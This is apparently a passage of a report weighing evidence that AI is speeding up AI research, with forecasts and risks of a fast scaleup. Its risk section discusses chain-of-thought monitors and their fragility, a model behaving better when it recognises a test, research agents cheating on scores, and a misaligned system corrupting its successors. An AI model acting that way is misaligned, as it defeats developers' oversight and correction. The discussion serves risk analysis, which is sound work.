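Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of uplift. Under this definition, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would value its current AI assistance as much as having no AI but getting four hours of work from each technical employee for every hour on the clock. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was worth that much when staff were reporting a fourfold gain.

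Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the eightfold increase would imply an overall research uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

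The uplift barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much faster to produce eight times the code. If they are easy to substitute, researchers would spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same output.

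The quality of the code matters more. A rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality. With that figure, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

An uplift of 2.5 in the spring is hard to reconcile with one of 10 in the autumn, although the two figures measure different things. Kwa counts only the help AI gives with coding, and code output per person was rising quickly, from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Still, a rise from 2.5 to 10 within months would probably require AI to have also begun speeding up much of the other work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results.

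### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure that wider contribution with an index of how far AI has automated the company's AI research, which it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

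In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, then sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how employees carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. A model could misjudge its own contribution in ways a second copy would not notice. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

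A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it does not mean that research sped up by a similar factor. Suppose the percentages were shares of the time the work would take without AI, and all of the work was necessary. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require AI to make people at least 7.4 times as fast at the other 74%. The index does not measure speed, so it can neither confirm nor rule out such a gain.

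Other records from Anthropic suggest that people are becoming the slowest part of the process. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents worked six hours interactively for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is work that counts of agent hours don't include.

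Claude's research judgement is improving too, though more gradually. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic's estimates of the overall speed-up rose over the same year. In April 2026 the company called it "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

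The private version of the August report was closer to METR's later view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures in the same report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

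### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published many measures of activity but no figure for the overall speed-up. At the start of 2026, its median researcher used coding agents modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown significantly too.

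AI was also taking over work that used to delay researchers. Fewer people asked for help on one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. But high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its counts of activity.

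Epoch AI made an outside estimate from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it asked language models to judge how long each contribution from 41 core developers would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days a developer contributed, the work would have taken more than 24 hours by this estimate, up from 2% of days a year earlier. No engineer could have done that much in a day unaided, so AI must have helped on those days. The result does not show how much AI helped on the other 92% of days, or how much faster OpenAI's models improved.

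Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

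A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, was more positive. In an interview, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). AI's contribution could have grown since the October finding, or it could have helped produce steady progress without speeding it up.

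Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have AI write most of their code, so if Anthropic's progress has doubled and Google DeepMind's has not, automating code cannot be enough by itself to double progress. Anthropic may have automated more of the rest of the work, or the two companies' indices may not measure the same thing.

### Looking for faster discovery

Ramez Naam, who wrote the sceptically titled September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate the length of task AI can handle in real research. Before that essay, he recalculated Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites his recalculation as one reason to question whether the jump was as large as it looked, and adds that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

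If AI is making research much faster, discoveries outside the companies should also be speeding up. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026.

Security research had sped up the most. People reported 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but the evidence was weaker. Researchers posted about twice as many combinatorics papers in July as in January, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from long-standing lists.

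METR found no clear acceleration in the discovery of more efficient algorithms, the kind of discovery closest to software progress in AI. It tracked seven measures with long records. For example, better software has added about 50 Elo points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013, with no recent change in pace. AI had made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain.

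METR calls this result somewhat puzzling, because AI systems had set records on individual optimisation problems at little cost. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve algorithms, or AI may be less suited to improving algorithms. Companies could also be keeping their best results secret, in which case progress inside Anthropic could be fast even though public records are flat.

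The gains companies have announced are small compared with a thousandfold scaleup. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model ran a training process that improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. Multiplying efficiency by 1,000 would take about 50 successive improvements of 15%.

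Revenue is another possible sign of acceleration, but companies' combined figures can be misleading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of a group of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Most of the rise in the growth rate comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company grows faster than before.

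### Three stages of the feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson says that METR's findings led him to expect full automation considerably sooner, because AI is speeding up research more than he had realised and is also improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that progress would accelerate after full automation.

For the second question, he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

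- higher capability scores produce more research labour
- more labour produces more total research effort
- more effort produces higher scores

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress in one year, and he would have expected such a large increase in useful labour to require a much larger rise. His conclusion depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

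Davidson has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments could hold researchers back. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. In the first version of his post, on 12 November, he wrote that this ruled out the strongest bottleneck views, but six days later he wrote only that it counted against them. He finds it more plausible that limited compute caps progress at several times today's pace, which a doubling does not test.

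METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so the assessment shows little about algorithms that work well only in ever larger training runs.

Davidson finds the third stage a bit stronger than before, because some recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than he had expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has more reason to revise their view of this stage upwards. If extra AI labour did not cause the acceleration, each unit of research effort must have achieved more, unless hiring or growth in compute for experiments also sped up significantly.

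The test from Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how close the whole loop is to sustaining itself. If r is 1, each point on the capability index must raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate. If the labour uplift at Anthropic rose from nothing to Cotra's tenfold estimate while the index rose 29 points, the increase would be about 8% a point. That is too little if r is 1, and close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues had estimated from older data. It would be just enough if r were 2.1, the highest value consistent with their figures, because the threshold would then be about 7%. But labour is only one part of research effort, so the true increase in research effort is probably less than 8% a point.

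This average could hide a stronger recent response, and the two indices may not be equivalent. Even so, a very large labour uplift is compatible with a loop that needs growing compute and new staff to sustain the higher rate of progress. Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He expects full automation to make AI progress much faster, even if progress does not keep accelerating afterwards.

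## Forecasts and expert surveys

Many well-informed people have made forecasts about automated AI research, but most forecast when AI will reach some milestone or how dangerous automated research would be. Few say how large a scaleup they expect, so only a handful of the forecasts help assess the claim of 10^3 to 10^10.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse.

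The exact count is uncertain, but it is a majority either way. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), one chart in Field and colleagues' study shows only 14 of the 25 ranking it as a serious or primary risk. The difference may be because Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts, while one author coded the other themes alone.

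Many of the researchers who worried about automation still doubted that it would cause explosive growth. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about such growth. Eleven researchers mentioned limited compute and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, describes similar disagreement over how likely rapid acceleration is.

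Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", which blurs the difference between steady and accelerating growth. They did not ask how large the explosion would be, so their result is a good reason to take automated research seriously, but not evidence that the gain would be thousandfold rather than thirtyfold.

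Some milestones that participants suggested are now close. One nonprofit researcher proposed watching for AI that gives researchers a tenfold uplift. A year later, Ajeya Cotra estimated, with great uncertainty, that the uplift at Anthropic was about tenfold.

### A survey question about effective compute

METR (2025) came closest to asking about a 10^3 scaleup, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

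At tenfold growth a year, six years of progress is a factor of 10^6, so compressing it into two years requires an average factor of 10^3 a year. This is stricter than requiring 10^3 in one year. If effective compute grew tenfold in 2027 and a thousandfold in 2028, the total would be 10^4 and the answer would be no. The deadline also lowers the probabilities, since someone certain of an explosion in 2031 could still have answered close to zero.

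The participants also gave probabilities that assumed particular advances in AI, which helps to separate the size of an acceleration from its date. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median probabilities were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The experts' answer is broadly in line with the 60% chance of a 10^3 scaleup in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

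Both groups thought post-training was the most likely source of a rapid acceleration and that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. This is consistent with an explosion driven mainly by software.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A wide gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration, which would mean a scaleup of roughly 10^10 in a year. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AI with human-level general ability. The superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

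These medians come from very few people, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the acceleration differently than METR intended. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, although four others had a relevant master's degree or research experience in machine learning.

### A panel on a broader milestone

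The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a much larger panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

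The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

These dates are for a much broader achievement than automated AI research, so AI research could be automated many years earlier. They also don't indicate how much effective compute would grow in between. But a panel that expected automated research soon, followed by a very large scaleup, would probably not expect general intelligence to arrive as late as mid-century.

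The panel answered before METR's autumn findings at Anthropic. The institute asked for the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. If this measure doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later found for 50% success, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

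### When AI research will be automated

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He chose the later date because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote in May. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw.

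Clark forecasts a date for automated AI research but doesn't say how much faster progress would then be. He argues that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, because most AI research consists of scaling up a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it. He expects these systems to progress more slowly than ones with original ideas.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, according to *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026). OpenAI is trying to build that system, so his prediction partly reflects the company's plans.

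In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave an earlier date. They all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI systems alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, the group's earliest forecast had been Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave the milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029.

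They used several methods to reach the new date:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
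| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the methods rely heavily on recent data about Anthropic. If those data overstate the acceleration, most of the dates are too early. The dates could also be too late, since several of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The group's earlier forecasts moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By December 2025, the group's median date for fully automated coding was three to five years later than it had previously forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in the group's forecasts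 to better modelling than to new evidence.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed it partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he had lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them, but the large revision came less than three months later.

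These forecasters are unusual in publishing their reasoning and checking their predictions, which makes their work more useful. But their dates have moved by years because of modelling choices and a few months of data, so 2027 deserves less confidence than the group's agreement suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

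### How much progress would follow

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the date of automation and the speed of progress afterwards. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. As of 13 November, he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

An important reason was mathematics, where AI systems had solved hundreds of significant problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, but had shown little sign that they could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly needs to know that a new training method works. This is a good argument for early automation but a weaker one for a large scaleup, because a system that finds improvements quickly could also run out of them quickly.

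On 9 November, Paul Christiano began the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. A week after that lecture, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

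Those are forecasts of a loss of control, which depends on safety measures as well as the speed of progress. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down, is more directly about speed. AI would have to take over the research and then improve very quickly, all within that year. If he expects superintelligence to come this way, he must think very fast progress after early automation has at least a one-in-three chance.

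Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Someone who gave a 70% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to this broader system by the end of that year would expect the second to follow the first within months in about five out of seven cases. That implies a fast explosion, but we can't tell from it how much effective compute would grow.

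AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next without extra training compute, and how much AI would speed up that work at each stage. Its median result is close to 10^10 in a year by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, while Greenblatt's forecast amounts to 10^4 to 10^5. These two forecasts, the METR pilot, and Davidson and Houlden's simulations are among the few forecasts that readers can compare with the claimed range, and most of them support its lower end better than its upper end.

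### Why the forecasts are not independent

People who study intelligence explosions are more likely than other AI researchers to think one is plausible. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and only 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The interviewers looked for sceptics, but the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of AI researchers hold each view.

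The Forecasting Research Institute recruits more widely. Its panel has over 330 experts, including economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. But many panelists probably know little about how AI companies do research.

In the interviews, researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former researcher at a leading company said that people inside had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one PhD student said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

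Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he argues against the company's commercial interests by calling for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He spoke as a private citizen, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he admitted few others share his view.

The November forecasts also share much of their evidence. METR's findings at Anthropic were the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's revision, and Patel and Christiano cited them too. Patel wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was already shortening his forecasts when he heard Christiano's interview, which led him to shorten them further.

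These forecasters reasonably learned from the same report and from one another. But if METR overestimated how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, several of their forecasts would be too early for the same reason. Counting them as separate confirmations would give far too much weight to one redacted assessment of one company.

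## How a one-year scaleup could lead to catastrophe

The danger of a sudden gain in effective compute lies in what the resulting AI systems might do, or what people might do with them. Most of these dangers would exist at today's pace too, so this section considers what speed adds. Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 raised the concern that AI development would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the concern that whoever automated AI research first would gain too much power.

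Several of the arguments concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Chan and colleagues think that losing control of highly capable misaligned systems, which pursue other goals, could in the extreme case lead to human extinction. They also expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, so slowing it down would delay those benefits.

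### Testing one generation and trusting the next

Developers test a new AI system, release it and fix the faults that appear. This works as long as each system is similar enough to the last for old lessons to apply. Ord warns that with larger jumps between releases, society would have to deal with much stronger systems without first having the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones.

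In a fast scaleup, a company would have to take larger steps between generations of AI systems or spend less time on each. With three months between generations, each step would be 5.6-fold if the scaleup over the year were 10^3 and 316-fold if it were 10^10, compared with 1.8-fold at the recent pace. If the company kept to 1.8-fold steps, it would have about a month to study each new system in a 10^3 scaleup and nine days in a 10^10 scaleup.

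AI might speed up that study as well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capability research and one in which it speeds up safety research. He is most afraid of a capability loop that runs at machine speed while safety research is still limited by a small number of people. His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such a system would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and could do much of the remaining work.

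*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an early experiment that gives this idea some support. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the score covers only those ten behaviours, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

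The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues found, a 5.6-fold step would add about 11 points and a 316-fold step about 37. The experiment's result is encouraging for small steps, but it is little evidence about large ones.

Even a chain of small steps could go wrong without any AI system trying to sabotage it, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. It argues that AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

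Many pieces of evidence can also fail together. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all miss the flaw when that assumption is wrong, the chance is at least 5%.

Human research has the same weakness, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, but in most fields later experiments expose the mistake. In alignment, the company might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system. Slower progress would give outside critics more time to find the faulty assumption before then.

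### Oversight when AI does the research

Lermen estimates how far human oversight could fall behind. If a company ran 10,000 AI researchers and each produced 1,000 tokens a second, their combined output would be about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could cover about 10^8 words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that output. Lermen calculates that growth in computing capacity alone would cut that share to about one millionth in four years.

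A software explosion could do much of this in one year. At Greenblatt's exchange rate, a 10^3 scaleup multiplies the AI workforce's output by about 53, which would leave the thousand readers with one part in 500,000. A 10^10 scaleup would leave them with about one part in five billion.

These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, since nobody reads everything that a large human organisation writes either. Managers rely on samples, summaries and colleagues who check each other's work. But copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes, so they are weaker checks on one another. Lermen adds that people stop double-checking an automated process once it has performed well for a while.

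Other AI systems can monitor far more text than people can. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can scan it for signs of trouble. Lermen considers this fragile, because models do not always write down what influences them, and automated researchers seeking efficiency might adopt designs that reason without words. In about 1% of transcripts from one set of tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test, while measurements of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in about 29%. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in real use.

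Automated research also gives a misaligned system a way to influence the systems that replace it. A developer can retire a model that only answers customers' questions, but a model that does AI research writes code and training data for its successor. Ord warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in the research will also lose the expertise to notice. Faster development lets a hidden fault reach more generations. If nobody finds the fault for three months, a company that trains a new system every three months has passed it on once, while one that does so every nine days has passed it on ten times.

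Chan and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests. These incidents are evidence that containment can fail, but not that a system would try to corrupt its successors. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that current models were probably not scheming, which he describes as actively pursuing power against their developers' wishes. He thinks that if automation comes soon, the first systems able to do alignment research might not be scheming either, because they would resemble those models. He also thinks developers could get useful work from a system they distrust by checking its results very thoroughly and blocking its other opportunities to do harm. He finds this option frightening and would use it only temporarily.

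Monitoring worked reasonably well in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their AI research agents tried, and none of these became a reported result. Most of the cheats were crude, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a system that was trying might be caught less often.

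### Progress that is easy to score

Automation may speed up capability research more than safety research. An AI company can measure many capability gains with tests that have right answers, so an automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Lermen argues that honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score.

This imbalance exists at any pace, but automation would make it worse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that capability research becomes ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. After a year, developers would have ten years' worth of new capabilities and three years' worth of new safety methods.

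How large the imbalance would be depends on how much of alignment research people can evaluate. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds:

- "number go up" research, which aims to improve a clear measurement
- "normal science", in which experiments and mathematics test ideas
- "conceptual research", in which people can only think and argue about whether an idea is right

Capability research has many clear measurements. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science and expects AI to automate it about as readily as physics or biology. Alignment research has some advantages, because its experiments run on computers and often need less compute than capability experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging work with no simple score, such as product designs and business plans.

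He is less hopeful about conceptual work, such as deciding whether a varied body of evidence justifies trusting a system. People have a poor record of settling such questions. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, experimenters could give physicists from other fields an AI system that has had no exposure to recent results in string theory, and test whether they can use it to reproduce those results.

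Chen and colleagues' main experiment tested the part of alignment that does have scores. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures in small models. For all ten, their top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. For seven, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

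The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The result still counts against a strong version of Lermen's argument, because automation can speed up the search for a fix when a safety problem has a good benchmark. The imbalance should therefore be worst for problems that nobody can yet measure.

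Some measurable problems may also take a long time to observe. Chen and colleagues note that certain failures might appear only when an agent works for days, so they think alignment could improve more slowly than capability. If a safety test took a month, the company's newest system by the end would have 1.8 times the effective compute of the tested system in a year with a 10^3 scaleup, and 6.8 times in a year with a 10^10 scaleup. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrain capabilities even if automated alignment research succeeds. He thinks trying to do a lot of this research in the middle of an explosion would be extremely dangerous.

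### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers progress at the same rate, but one is three months behind the other. The table shows the size of the gap at three rates of growth. The last column uses Greenblatt's guess that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability.

| Growth in effective compute over a year | Leader's advantage | Time to gain as much at tenfold a year | Difference in ability (standard deviations) |
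|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3 months | 0.3 |
| 10^3 | 5.6× | 9 months | 0.9 |
| 10^10 | 316× | 2.5 years | 3.0 |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats a thousandfold gain as roughly one jump between major models, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the bottom row, a three-month lead amounts to most of such a jump.

The table uses average rates. If growth accelerates, the same lead in months puts a rival further behind towards the end. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, a rival that automates its research three months after the leader is behind by a factor of about 1.6 when it starts. By the time the leader has completed nine doublings, the rival is behind by a factor of about 14, although it has followed the same path.

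Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A few people with secret access to the strongest systems could use them to sway important officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate, which would make it easier to seize or keep power.

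According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, an explosion driven by software alone would concentrate power the most, because it would need only existing chips and the best algorithms. They expect it to happen in the United States and think a single company could pull far ahead. If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence over it.

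A rival that expects to fall hundreds of times behind within months has a reason to threaten or attack while it still can. This danger arises if the rival believes the explosion is about to happen, even if it never does.

Technology also spreads, which could keep any lead small. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* reports that public benchmarks could understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lags may be longer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

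But a lag that stays constant in months produces a larger gap when progress is faster. If followers are four months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.2 when progress is tenfold a year, 10 when it is 10^3 a year, and more than 2,000 when it is 10^10. To keep the leader's advantage at a factor of 2.2, followers would have to cut their lag to about 40 days at 10^3 a year and 12 days at 10^10. That would be hard if the leader used its newest systems only for its own research, because rivals could not study or copy them. The spread of technology might therefore limit the gap at the bottom of the claimed range, but probably not at the top.

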